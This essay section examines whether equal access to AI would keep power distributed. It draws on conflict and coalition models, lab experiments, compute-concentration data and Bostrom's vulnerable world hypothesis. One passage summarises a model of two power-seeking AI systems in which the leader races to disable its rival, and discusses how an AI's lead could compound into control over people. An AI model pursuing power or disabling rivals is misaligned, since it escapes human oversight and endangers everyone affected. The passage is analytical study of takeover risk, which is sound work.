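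So someone can submit to an equal merely because the equal cares more about winning. A person obsessed with ruling might have this advantage over neighbours who mostly want to get on with their lives. Defenders can have it too, since people may care more about keeping their homes than an invader cares about taking them. Nor does the person who cares less always submit. Under the first formula, with $m$ at 1, both would fight and the one who cares more would win 80% of the time.

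Nobody knows what $m$ would be in a conflict fought with advanced AI. Hao Jia and Skaperdas (2011) explain that it is hard to estimate even for past wars, because the data are poor and the relationship can change abruptly during the period researchers want to study. Armies also choose when to fight partly based on whether they expect to win, so the battles that happen are a biased sample of possible battles.

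### When anarchy lasts

Hirshleifer also asked when independent powers can survive under "anarchy", which here means only that there is no government above them. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), he concluded that anarchy lasts only if decisiveness is low enough and incomes stay above the minimum people need to survive.

A simple example shows why decisiveness matters. Two clans share a valley, and each uses the same fraction of its land to feed fighters. They fight every year, and the contest function determines how much of the valley each ends up with. A clan with $r$ times as much land as its rival has $r$ times as many fighters, so next year it will have $r^m$ times as much land.

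If $m$ is 0.5, a twofold lead shrinks to 1.41 times after one year, 1.19 after two and 1.09 after three. If $m$ is 1, the lead stays twofold. If $m$ is 2, it grows to 4 times, then 16, then 256, and the weaker clan soon loses. The clans can therefore recover from a chance imbalance only when $m$ is below 1.

Decisiveness also affects how well people live. Suppose each clan chooses how much to devote to fighting so that it has the most left over in the long run. With two equal clans, each devotes a share $m/(2-m)$ of its resources to fighting, which is a third when $m$ is 0.5 and 82% when $m$ is 0.9. As the number of equal clans grows, the share approaches $m$, so at $m = 0.5$ it rises from a third to a half. Spreading power among more contenders can thus leave them all poorer. If what remains is too little to live on, the arrangement collapses even though no clan was winning.

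Hirshleifer (2000) later argued that because each success makes the next one easier, one side will probably dominate in the long run unless decisiveness ($m$) is fairly low. But he treated each side as a single person. In *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, Hausken (2006) allowed for group members who would rather leave the fighting to others. He found that groups could keep both fighting and producing even when $m$ was above 1, although the balance became easier to upset as $m$ rose.

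When soldiers hide instead of fighting, their side's advantage has less effect, so some cowardice may help keep the peace between groups. Obedient robots wouldn't hide, so if they replaced soldiers, Hirshleifer's stricter condition would probably be the better guide.

### When a majority can remove the rest

Clans are already organised, but people with identical assistants would first have to decide whom to join. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled that choice in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). In their model, any group with more than half the total power can remove everyone else for good. Those who remain share a fixed prize in proportion to their power, so everyone wants to be in as small a coalition as possible. But promises aren't binding, so once a coalition has removed its enemies, some of its members can turn on the others.

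People who foresee this will join a majority only if the majority would hold together afterwards. A group is therefore stable if no majority inside it is stable. We can work out which group sizes are stable one at a time, starting with the case where everyone is exactly equal.

One person alone is stable, and so are two, because neither has more than half the power. Three are unstable, because any two of them form a majority and would be safe from each other once the third was gone.

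A group of four is stable. Removing one person would take a majority of three, but those three would then shrink to two, so each would worry about being next. Groups of five, six or seven are unstable because four members form a majority that would be stable on its own. A group of eight is stable because any majority would have five, six or seven members, and groups of those sizes are unstable. The stable sizes are therefore 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

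If people are slightly unequal in power, a group of two is no longer stable, because the stronger person has more than half of the power and can remove the other. This makes a group of three stable, since if two of them removed the third, the stronger of the two could then remove the weaker. In a group of six, the three strongest have slightly more than half of the power and can remove the others. The stable sizes become 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on.

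| People at the start | Left if exactly equal | Left if slightly unequal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 4 | 7 |
| 8 | 8 | 7 |

In this model, 64 of a hundred exactly equal people would remove the other 36, but if the hundred were slightly unequal, 63 would remove 37. A tiny inequality can therefore determine whether someone survives, and under Premise 2, power is only *roughly* equal.

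Soviet politics after Lenin's death looked somewhat like this. Stalin first joined Zinoviev and Kamenev against Trotsky, then joined Bukharin against Zinoviev and Kamenev, and then turned on Bukharin. He had all four killed by 1940.

The model leaves out a great deal, including friendship, conscience and the option of moving away. In the model, 64 people can find each other and agree on whom to attack as easily as two can. Good AI assistants would make this kind of coordination easier, so a drawback of tools that help people organise against a ruler is that they also help people organise attacks on each other. Fighting also does no damage in the model. If four people remove a fifth person, each one's share rises from 20% to 25%, but if the fight destroys more than a fifth of the prize, all four end up worse off.

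The majority is also certain to win, as in Lanchester's equations. Suppose instead that the contest function decides the fight, that the winners share everything equally and that the losers get nothing. If $m$ is 1, four people attacking a fifth win 80% of the time and then get 25% each. Their expected share is $0.8 \times 0.25 = 20\%$, exactly what they had before. The same holds for an alliance of $n$ people out of any number $N$, because

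$$\frac{n}{N} \times \frac{1}{n} = \frac{1}{N}$$

A majority gains by attacking when $m$ is above 1 and loses when $m$ is below 1. So equal technology protects a minority fairly well when outnumbering the other side helps only a little, but poorly when it helps a lot.

The model's fixed prize also matters. An attacker gains nothing by removing a farmer whose only wealth is what he grows himself, but might profit by forcing him to hand over half his crop. Oil fields and automated factories are closer to a fixed prize, because they remain just as valuable after their owner is gone.

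Binding promises might make things worse. If 51 people out of a hundred could commit never to turn on each other, they could safely rob the other 49, whereas without such promises a majority that small would break up. But all hundred could also commit to defend anyone who was attacked, as states try to do in a system of collective security. *Stability in Anarchic International Systems* models when such a system, or a balance of power, would preserve every state without an outside enforcer. Collective security is hard to achieve because each member has to believe that the others will risk a war to defend someone else.

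The results change again when people can pay for political support. Yao considers coalitions formed this way under an autocrat in *Political Equality, Coalition Formation, and Economic Performance in Autocracies*. A ruling coalition is then safe from splitting only if every pair of groups in it has similar power relative to the autocrat's. The more pairs of groups in a society meet this condition, the more inclusive the final coalition is and the more the society produces. This is a better result for people who want to spread power, but it also means that similar strength can help hold rulers together as well as help people resist them.

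### Equals in the laboratory

Economists have also created small anarchies in the laboratory, which Benjamin Powell and Bart Wilson called "Hobbesian jungles". Participants can typically earn money by producing, take other people's money, or spend their own on defence.

Protection groups might fix the problem. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people without a government would form associations to protect their members. He expected one association to become dominant in each area and develop into a minimal state without violating anyone's rights.

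Smith, Skarbek and Wilson, in *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict*, tested part of this idea. They gave participants a commodity they could use to earn money, plunder others or protect themselves. Participants could form groups and pool their resources in the main version of the experiment but not in the comparison version. The groups did not increase cooperation and may have made conflict worse. A likely reason is that people who pool resources for defence can also use them to attack, and their neighbours cannot tell which they intend.

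Another experiment, in *Competition or Collusion*, separated those who could fight from those who produced. Armed "elites" sold protection to "peasants", and the experimenters varied how much access the two groups had to each other. With greater access, the elites competed for the peasants, so they took less tribute but fought each other much more and destroyed more wealth. People who depend on a few AI companies for their security might face a similar choice.

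Laboratory groups did much better in a related game after the experimenters added a government. Producers then spent a lot of time on defence, but almost nobody preyed on them. The experimenters gave the government only one job, to maximise what the producers could consume. The result shows how useful a coordinator can be, but the experiment left out the corruptible ruler whom wide distribution is supposed to guard against.

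These experiments are weak evidence about how a whole society would behave, because participants lose small sums instead of their homes or lives and haven't had years to build reputations. But the results suggest that equal starting positions and the freedom to form groups aren't enough to produce peace.

### How small leads grow

People who start with equal power may not stay equal. *Power Consolidation in Groups* (Papazyan, 2024) models a society of families who inherit power, invest in more of it and compete for resources. In the model, equal power can last in a small society, but in a large enough one with unrestrained competition, power always ends up with one or a few families.

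Papazyan's use of the contest function based on differences helps explain the result. Under that function, the benefit of a little more power is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is a family's chance of winning. For two equal families this is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. For each of a hundred equal families it is only $0.01 \times 0.99 \approx 0.01$, so none of them has much reason to invest. If one family raises its chance to 10%, its figure rises to 0.09, which gives it about nine times as much reason to invest as before, while the others have slightly less. As it pulls further ahead, the others give up.

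The leading family doesn't need better technology than the others to pull ahead, which is a serious problem for a plan to give billions of people equal tools. However, the model leaves out alliances. The families compete one by one, so the hundred never combine against the leader.

Leads can also grow through economies of scale. Vitalik Buterin gives the example of a group that has twice another's resources and makes slightly more than twice the progress, so that after a year it has 2.02 times as much. With $m$ at 1, its chance of winning a fight rises only slightly, from 66.7% to 66.9%. If the lead keeps growing by 1% a year, it takes about 70 years to become fourfold and about 160 to become tenfold. But if AI allowed a year's growth to happen in a month, the lead would become fourfold in under six years.

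In New Zealand's Musket Wars, one tribe's lead in weapons grew before its rivals caught up. In 1821 the Ngāpuhi leader Hongi Hika returned from a trip to England and Sydney with several hundred muskets, when most tribes further south had few or none. Ngāpuhi war parties killed or captured thousands of people. They put captives to work growing potatoes and preparing flax, which they could trade for more muskets. But the other tribes also traded with Europeans, and by the 1830s most of them had muskets too. The fighting then declined, partly because attacking had become so dangerous. Exhaustion and the spread of Christianity probably also helped.

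The spread of muskets eventually restored a balance between the tribes, which supports the case for wide distribution. But the tribes that got muskets last had already lost many of their people.

### Whether others can stop a leader

Weaker parties can unite against a stronger one, and Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model allows for that. Suppose three people have powers of 3, 4 and 5, and a fourth arrives with a power of 10. The first three have 12 of the total of 22, so they can remove the newcomer. They will then stay together, because if two of them removed the third, the stronger of the two could remove the other. The newcomer's large lead is dangerous to them in this example, because nobody can safely ally with someone strong enough to turn on any one or two of the others after winning.

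In strategy games such as *Civilization*, a player who gets ahead of computer-controlled opponents tends to keep growing until victory is inevitable. Human opponents see this coming and join forces, often until there are two blocs of about equal strength. Some people expect advanced AI systems to join forces in the same way, so that a system with a small lead could beat any one rival but not several at once.

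Real alliances are less dependable than those in games. Governments care about things other than relative power, and for most of history they communicated slowly. After becoming emperor, Napoleon defeated three coalitions before a fourth forced him to abdicate in 1814. A leader can also pay some rivals to stay out while attacking others, as the ruler did with Ben in Weingast's game.

An alliance also has to form in time. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a race between two power-seeking AI systems, the first of which tries to disable the second. The leader succeeds if

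$$T_A < T_L + T_D$$

where $T_A$ is the time it takes to prepare an attack, $T_L$ is how far the rival lags behind, and $T_D$ is the time it takes to prepare a defence. How long the systems take to become dangerous makes no difference, as long as it is the same for both.

The leader is almost certain to win if the rival is about 60 days behind, an attack takes 6 days and a defence takes 3. If the rival is only 15 days behind and an attack takes 30 days, the leader's chance of winning falls to about 0.3%, assuming each estimate could be off by a few days. More competitors would probably mean shorter lags, which is a reason to want many AI developers instead of two or three.

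People who doubt that one AI could overtake all the others similarly argue that the leader would have to improve itself much faster than its rivals could close the gap. If a better model takes four months to train and the nearest rival is two months behind, the leader is never more than one generation ahead. If each generation took a day, the same two-month lead would be about sixty generations.

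They also expect diminishing returns, because AI developers have needed ever more computing power for each further improvement. Even with a much better AI, the leader would still have to turn that advantage into control over other people. Winning elections or buying up most of the world's computer chips would probably take years, by which time others would have caught up. Breaking into rivals' computers and sabotaging their work might take only days, so whether the leader gains control depends heavily on how well rivals defend their computers.

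This argument is persuasive about leads of a few weeks when progress depends on slow things like building data centres. It is weaker if AI systems learn to improve themselves without training a new model each time. AI could also remove one of the brakes on human empires, which often stop growing when officials pursue their own interests and the centre loses control of the provinces. Millions of copies of one AI might not have that problem, and its lead could go on compounding for much longer. ("Why the same technology does not give everyone the same capability" looks at how unequal skill and computing power would add to such leads.)

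Alliances also protect their members better than they protect outsiders. In 1807, Napoleon set up a small Polish state. After Russia, Prussia and Austria helped to defeat him, they divided nearly all of that state among themselves at the Congress of Vienna in 1815.

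## Why the same technology does not give everyone the same capability

People who use the same AI assistant rarely have the same computers, skills or allies, and somebody else can usually switch it off. Premise 2 requires these differences to be small enough that equal access gives people roughly equal usable power. Some of these differences are small and shrinking, but others are very large.

### Using a model without controlling it

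Vitalik Buterin (2025) argues in *I support it only if it's open source* that newer technologies make it easier to give people a product while withholding rights to it. Someone who bought a bicycle in 1950 could take it apart and repair it, and the manufacturer could not disable it. A networked car, however, may stop working when its manufacturer shuts down, and a voice-controlled light bulb may also send its owner's private information to Google or Apple.

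Most people use AI that its provider can withdraw. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access to its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people.

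The commerce secretary's letter gave no reason for the restrictions, according to Bloomberg's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around the safeguards that keep Fable 5 from helping hackers. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* reports that access began to return on 1 July, after the company promised to address the security risks and work with the government on standards for future models.

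Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. American customers also lost access, although the order was not aimed at them. Ten months earlier, Buterin had written that a government that controls access to a technology may want its own citizens to have equal access, but that no powerful body is responsible for ensuring equality between countries.

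Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* describes an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen some answers when users appeared to be training competing AI systems. The company reversed it after researchers objected. Customers notice when a model disappears, but under such a policy, two people could use what looked like the same product without knowing that it worked worse for one of them.

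Buterin's remedy is to support many new technologies only if they are open source, meaning that anyone can see how they work and build on them. People could then check what a product does, repair it and learn to make it themselves, and the manufacturer could not disable it remotely. An open-weight AI model provides some of these benefits, since the developer can't take back a downloaded copy, but developers usually keep the training data private. Most owners would still have to trust an expert to look for hidden loyalties, although they could at least choose the expert.

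Buterin doesn't want to hurry every technology along, even in the open. His short list of exceptions includes weapons and superintelligent AI.

### Who can use the best AI in late 2026

Anthropic's customers don't all get the same capability, even when nobody has cut off their access. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but the public got Fable 5, which routes certain questions about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model. A smaller group got Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted. In April, Anthropic had limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, and in June OpenAI agreed to a government request to offer GPT-5.6 Sol first to partners the administration had approved.

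On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could catch up, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Customers can still use the models already on sale. The company also delayed the early training of its next model from November to January, and said it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future ones.

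Two weeks is a short wait, but if the pause on general release lasts for months, Anthropic's researchers could be working with models that nobody outside the company can buy. Forethought's report on coups warned about this kind of exclusive access, which Anthropic may create by trying to be careful.

People who want to control a model as well as use it have to accept a weaker one. The research group Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. That gap in capability was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In hacking, the lag was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August that the UK's AI Security Institute had put it at four to seven months.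 These comparisons presumably understate how far open-weight models are behind the models that companies keep to themselves.

A four-month lag behind the newest model hardly matters to a bus driver who wants to read the city's accounts. It matters much more to someone defending a hospital's computers against an attacker who has that model, or to someone trailing in a race where the leader's advantage compounds.

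Home computers are less capable still. The essay *All Watched Over* recalls the hobbyists of the 1970s who hoped that small, cheap computers would take power away from the owners of big ones. The personal computer came out of that movement, but the essay points out that AI systems are getting bigger and moving into ever larger data centres. Smaller models are improving too, though. According to Epoch AI, in August 2025 models that fitted on a consumer graphics chip matched the best AI of a year earlier or less. People at home therefore keep gaining capabilities that the leaders already had, but they remain behind because the best current AI still needs a data centre.

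### One copy or a million

Two people with the same model can also differ in how much they can use it, depending on their computing capacity. AI runs on specialised chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and researchers measure computing capacity in equivalents of one such chip, Nvidia's H100.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 5 million H100 chips. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rented abroad. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024.

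Many of the companies that build AI rent their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated how much capacity five leading developers were using in December 2025:

| Developer | H100 equivalents in use | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
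| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Epoch AI estimated that these five probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power, so a lot of it serves other people. But many of those people rent it from the same few cloud companies, and they can lose access to a data centre just as a customer can lose access to a model.

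The world does not yet have enough hardware to give everyone the best AI all the time. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million frontier agents at once, or about one for every 50 to 250 people. The same hardware could instead run billions of agents that use efficient open models. So everyone may soon be able to have a good assistant that is always on, but only if most people accept one that is not the best.

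One company can run a very large workforce. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could deploy the equivalent of 7 million digital workers, more than three times the workforce of the world's largest employer. The estimate is very rough. One of its two methods, based on how much text GPT-5 had to process to do an hour of a programmer's work, gave a range of 2.4 million to 24 million.

How much the extra copies are worth depends on the task. Suppose one copy has a chance $q$ of solving a problem, the attempts are independent, and it is easy to recognise a correct answer. The chance that at least one of $n$ copies succeeds is

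$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

| Chance for one copy | With 100 copies | With 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A rich person gains little from using a thousand copies of an AI model to write a letter of complaint, because one copy will usually do it well. The thousand copies make a huge difference to someone looking for a rare flaw in a bank's software. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the advantage is smaller in practice than in the table. Large projects also need someone to divide the work and combine the results. Phil Trammell argues in an Epoch AI report that this could limit what even millions of AI researchers achieve.

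AI is also getting cheaper quickly. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of a given level of performance on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year. Epoch AI's more recent estimate, from a different set of tests, is a factor of 13. Falling prices help the poor a great deal in absolute terms but don't change the ratio between what rich and poor can buy. If one person spends $10 a month on AI and a company spends $10 million, a tenfold fall in price gives each ten times as much, and the company still has a million times as much as the person.

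Lower prices and better models do reduce the number of tasks on which that ratio matters. One copy may now solve a problem 90% of the time, up from 1% last year, which leaves a person with a single copy nearly as well off as the company on that problem. But a struggle for power is likely to depend on the tasks that are still hard, which is a difficulty for premise 2. The leading developers are also spending more on computing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on it in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

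### Who gains most from the same assistant

Several early experiments suggested that AI would narrow differences in skill. *Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2023) studied about 5,000 customer-support workers whose employer gradually introduced an AI assistant that monitored conversations and suggested replies. With the assistant, workers resolved around 15% more problems per hour on average, and the least skilled and newest workers improved by roughly 30%. The best workers became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little.

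The assistant had learned from the company's past conversations, including those of its best workers, so it passed on to beginners what the experts already knew. This may be why the experts gained so little.

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Nicholas Otis and colleagues (2023), describes an experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, in which a randomly chosen group was given an AI adviser on WhatsApp. On average, the adviser had no effect on revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing well gained 15 to 20%, depending on the version of the paper, while those whose businesses had been doing badly lost 8 to 10%. Judging from the records of their conversations, the struggling owners seem to have asked about harder problems.

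A support worker gets a suggested reply to a specific question and soon sees whether the customer is satisfied. A shopkeeper has to decide what to ask the adviser, which of five plausible suggestions suits the shop, and when to ignore the advice. Someone already good at running a shop is probably better at making these decisions.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2023) found that the effect of AI on the work of 758 management consultants depended on the task and on the consultant's skill. On tasks that suited the AI, it improved the weaker consultants' work by 43% and the stronger consultants' work by 17%. On a task chosen because the AI tended to get it wrong, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it.

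Keeping a ruler in check is more like running a shop than answering support calls, because citizens have to work out which official to suspect, whether a leaked document is real and when a protest would do more harm than good, and they don't find out right away whether they were right. So the Kenyan result is the more worrying one for premise 2.

However, all three experiments used AI that is primitive by 2026 standards. Newer models make fewer mistakes and can carry out a whole job themselves, which leaves less for the user to get wrong. If that continues, the user's skill may matter less, and having better AI than others may matter more.

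### When one side has the better agent

In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic gave 69 of its employees $100 each and had Claude models buy and sell the employees' belongings for them. The models made 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total. People represented by a stronger model got better deals, and those with a weaker one did not seem to notice that they were doing worse.

The sums were small and the traders were colleagues, so nobody had much reason to be ruthless. But *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also found large differences between models in simulated haggling between AI agents over consumer products. Some agents went over their buyer's budget or accepted deals that made no sense.

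The side that makes more deals has more reason to pay for a good agent. Suppose a landlord has 5,000 tenants who each pay $1,500 a month, and a better agent could get 2% more from each of them. Each tenant would lose $360 a year, and the landlord would gain $1.8 million. It would make sense for the landlord to spend a million dollars on the agent, but not for any tenant to spend more than $360 to match it, even if every tenant were as rich as the landlord.

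The tenants could solve the problem by sharing an agent as good as the landlord's. They would have to find each other, agree on what the agent should ask for, collect the money and choose somebody to manage it.

### The same software, different influence

Whoever manages the tenants' agent may gain power over the tenants. The sociologist Robert Michels made the general argument in *Political Parties* (1911), drawing mainly on the German Social Democrats, who were as committed to equality as any large party of the time. A big organisation can't decide everything in a meeting of all its members, so it appoints officials. The officials learn how things work, control its funds and newspapers, and become hard to replace, while most members are too busy to supervise them. Michels concluded that "who says organization, says oligarchy", and called this an iron law.

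Online communities are a good test because their members already have the same tools. A wiki is a website that its readers write together. Anyone can edit a typical one, and the software is free. In *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (2014), Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill followed 683 wikis as they grew. They expected the early administrators to entrench themselves if Michels was right, and they found roughly this. As a wiki gained contributors, it became less likely to appoint new administrators, and the existing ones undid more of the work of experienced contributors who were not administrators.

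This could partly be good management, since a large wiki attracts more quarrels and has more to protect. The administrators also have little power over anyone, because an unhappy contributor can copy the text and start another wiki, which is easier than copying a country or a data centre.

Decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, are blockchain organisations that try to do without officials. Members vote with digital tokens, software carries out the result, and anyone can read the code and check the count. But the analytics company Chainalysis reported in 2022 that in several major DAOs, fewer than 1% of token holders had 90% of the voting power.

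Robin Fritsch, Marino Müller and Roger Wattenhofer (2022) also found votes concentrated in a few hands in the three well-known DAOs they examined in *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance*. The largest voters rarely changed an outcome that the smaller voters would have chosen. This is mildly reassuring, but those few voters could still get their way if they disagreed with everyone else. DAOs are also a less pure test of Michels than wikis are, because people can buy votes. The code counted every token equally, so inequality among the buyers carried over into their voting power.

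*Why decentralization is always ripe for co-optation* argues more broadly that a technology that gives everyone new means also gives them to people who are already powerful, so what matters is whom it helps faster. Part of its evidence is American basketball, where results have become more predictable even though leagues have changed the rules for over a century to keep teams evenly matched. If one team beats a second and the second beats a third, the first is now more likely to beat the third than it used to be. The essay takes this to mean that the teams have grown further apart in skill, although a game that depended less on luck would produce the same pattern.

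Michels's law has exceptions. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied the American printers' union, where two parties had regularly defeated each other in elections for decades. This competition depended partly on conditions that had little to do with the tools the members owned. Printers had many clubs of their own where they could learn politics without the leaders' help, and a defeated leader could go back to a printing job that paid nearly as well.

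AI assistants might weaken one cause of oligarchy. If an assistant read every proposal and explained to each member how it would affect them, officials could rely less on members being too busy to read the proposals themselves. But the officials would have assistants too, along with the funds, the membership list and the right to set the agenda.

### Where a cheap tool is enough

Cheap AI can still benefit people with little power despite these gaps. Stanford HAI (2026) estimates that American consumers get $172 billion a year in benefit from generative AI beyond what they pay for it. That is about $500 for each American, although the institute adds that the gains from AI are unevenly spread. Someone who could never afford a lawyer, a tutor or a programmer gains more from access to one through AI than a company that already has hundreds gains from adding another.

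These gains mostly increase people's power to do things. They can also reduce other people's power over them, particularly when a task requires a certain level of capability and more adds little. For example, a tenant who receives an eviction notice may learn from a free assistant that the notice period was too short. The landlord can't change that fact, even by running a million copies of a better model. The tenant can stay if a court will hear the case and enforce its decision.

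If the landlord can keep appealing, raise new arguments each week and wait for the tenant to run out of time or money, the million copies become useful again. The assistant still helps the tenant, but it helps more if the court limits these tactics.

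## When one corrupt person can harm everyone

A tenant who loses a home through an unfair eviction may later win compensation, and voters can remove a mayor who steals. Such remedies come after the abuse, so the argument also needs premise 4, that no single holder of a technology can do irreparable harm. Whether this premise holds depends mostly on how many people would have to misuse the technology to cause such harm.

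### A majority, or just one

Suppose 30% of the people who might run a town are corrupt, independently of each other. If one of them runs it alone, the chance of corrupt government is 30%. If a council of three decides by majority vote, at least two members have to be corrupt, and the chance falls to 22%. With eleven members, at least six have to be corrupt, and the chance falls to 8%.

Now give each member a button that blows up the town, and assume that corrupt members would press it. One is enough, so the chance of disaster with $n$ members is $1 - 0.7^n$:

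| Members | Harm needs a majority | One is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 22% | 66% |
| 11 | 8% | 98% |
| 101 | 0.001% | almost 100% |

The people are the same in both columns. Adding members protects the town from bad votes and exposes it to bad individuals. (It protects against bad votes only if most people are honest. If 60% were corrupt, a council of eleven would have a corrupt majority 75% of the time.)

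Very few people would blow up a town, but very many may have the technology to do it. If each holder has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of using it to cause a catastrophe, a million holders create a 0.1% chance of at least one catastrophe each year. Eight billion holders raise that chance to 99.97%, with an average of about eight catastrophes a year. Even if each person were a thousand times less dangerous, eight billion holders would have a 55% chance of causing at least one catastrophe in a century.

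These figures assume that whether one councillor is corrupt is independent of whether the others are, but councillors may belong to the same party, and a war can change many people at once. Correlation weakens both effects. Suppose that 10% of possible councillors are corrupt in good times and 50% in bad times, and that both are equally likely. The average is still 30%, but a council of eleven now has a 25% chance of a corrupt majority instead of 8%. The chance that it has at least one corrupt member falls from 98% to 84%. If either all eleven were corrupt or none were, both chances would be 30%, the same as with a single ruler.

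Correlation also changes the result for eight billion people. Suppose nobody attacks in ordinary years, but one year in a hundred brings a crisis that raises each person's risk of attacking to one in ten million. The average risk per person is still one in a billion a year, but the yearly chance of at least one attack drops from 99.97% to 1%. That is much better, even though about 800 people would attack in a crisis year. If only a million people held the technology, correlation would hardly change the yearly chance.

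Rules can change how many people it takes to cause harm. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot, alone in the cockpit, deliberately crashed his airliner in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Many airlines then required two people in the cockpit at all times. American missile crews also need two people to carry out a launch, though the president alone can order it. Nobody can enforce such a rule on a weapon that one person can make at home.

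### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers what would happen if somebody invented such a weapon. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back.

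Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". A real nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines a world where it needed only glass, metal and a battery. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted to keep the method secret. But to persuade colleagues to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the idea. If a government had banned nuclear physics, unemployed physicists would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out.

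In Bostrom's optimistic scenario, governments might have responded to the destruction of the first few cities by confiscating glass and batteries, raiding homes and executing people who kept the materials. In his pessimistic scenario, factions might have fought civil wars with nuclear weapons until society was too ruined for anyone to build another bomb.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose, and no institution can reliably solve global problems when countries' vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Many people are selfish, and a few, whom Bostrom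 calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as 15% of the world's population dying, now more than 1.2 billion people, or world output falling by over half for more than a decade.

The apocalyptic residual is a different problem from ordinary corruption. The threat of prison may deter a corrupt official, who wants to live to spend the money, but it won't deter someone who expects to die in the attack. Premise 4 could therefore fail even in a society whose officials were all honest.

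Bostrom's general remedies are much stronger preventive policing and global governance. Policing would have to make it almost impossible for anyone to use the weapon. He thinks this would require real-time surveillance of the whole world, in some cases already in place before the weapon is invented. Global governance would deal with states that refuse to police their own people, or that race each other to build a weapon that gives an advantage to whoever strikes first.

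He also suggests narrower measures for particular dangers. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed to own a machine to make it. A would-be attacker would then need someone else's cooperation, much as a pilot does under the two-person rule.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable to individuals, and warned that relying too much on governance is dangerous. His warning matters even if he is wrong about vulnerability, because a world government with enough power to stop every bomb-maker could also use that power to suppress all its opponents.

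### The case for a monopoly

The forum post *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* applies similar reasoning to AI. Its argument goes roughly like this:

1. Advanced AI will make at least one weapon that is cheap, devastating and practically impossible to defend against.
2. If many people can make the weapon, somebody will use it.
3. The threat of retaliation can't prevent this once there are many possible attackers.
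4. Somebody therefore has to keep such AI from spreading in the first place.
5. Only an authority with a large advantage over everyone else can do that.
6. Most people could live well under such an authority.

According to the post, the United States and China are likely to take over the first laboratories that build superintelligence and then stop anyone else from building it. Ordinary people could still use very capable AI with the dangerous capabilities removed, such as a superhuman medical researcher that would not help with biological weapons. The post argues that governments should act early, because AI gets cheaper to train each year and enforcement would become more intrusive the longer they waited.

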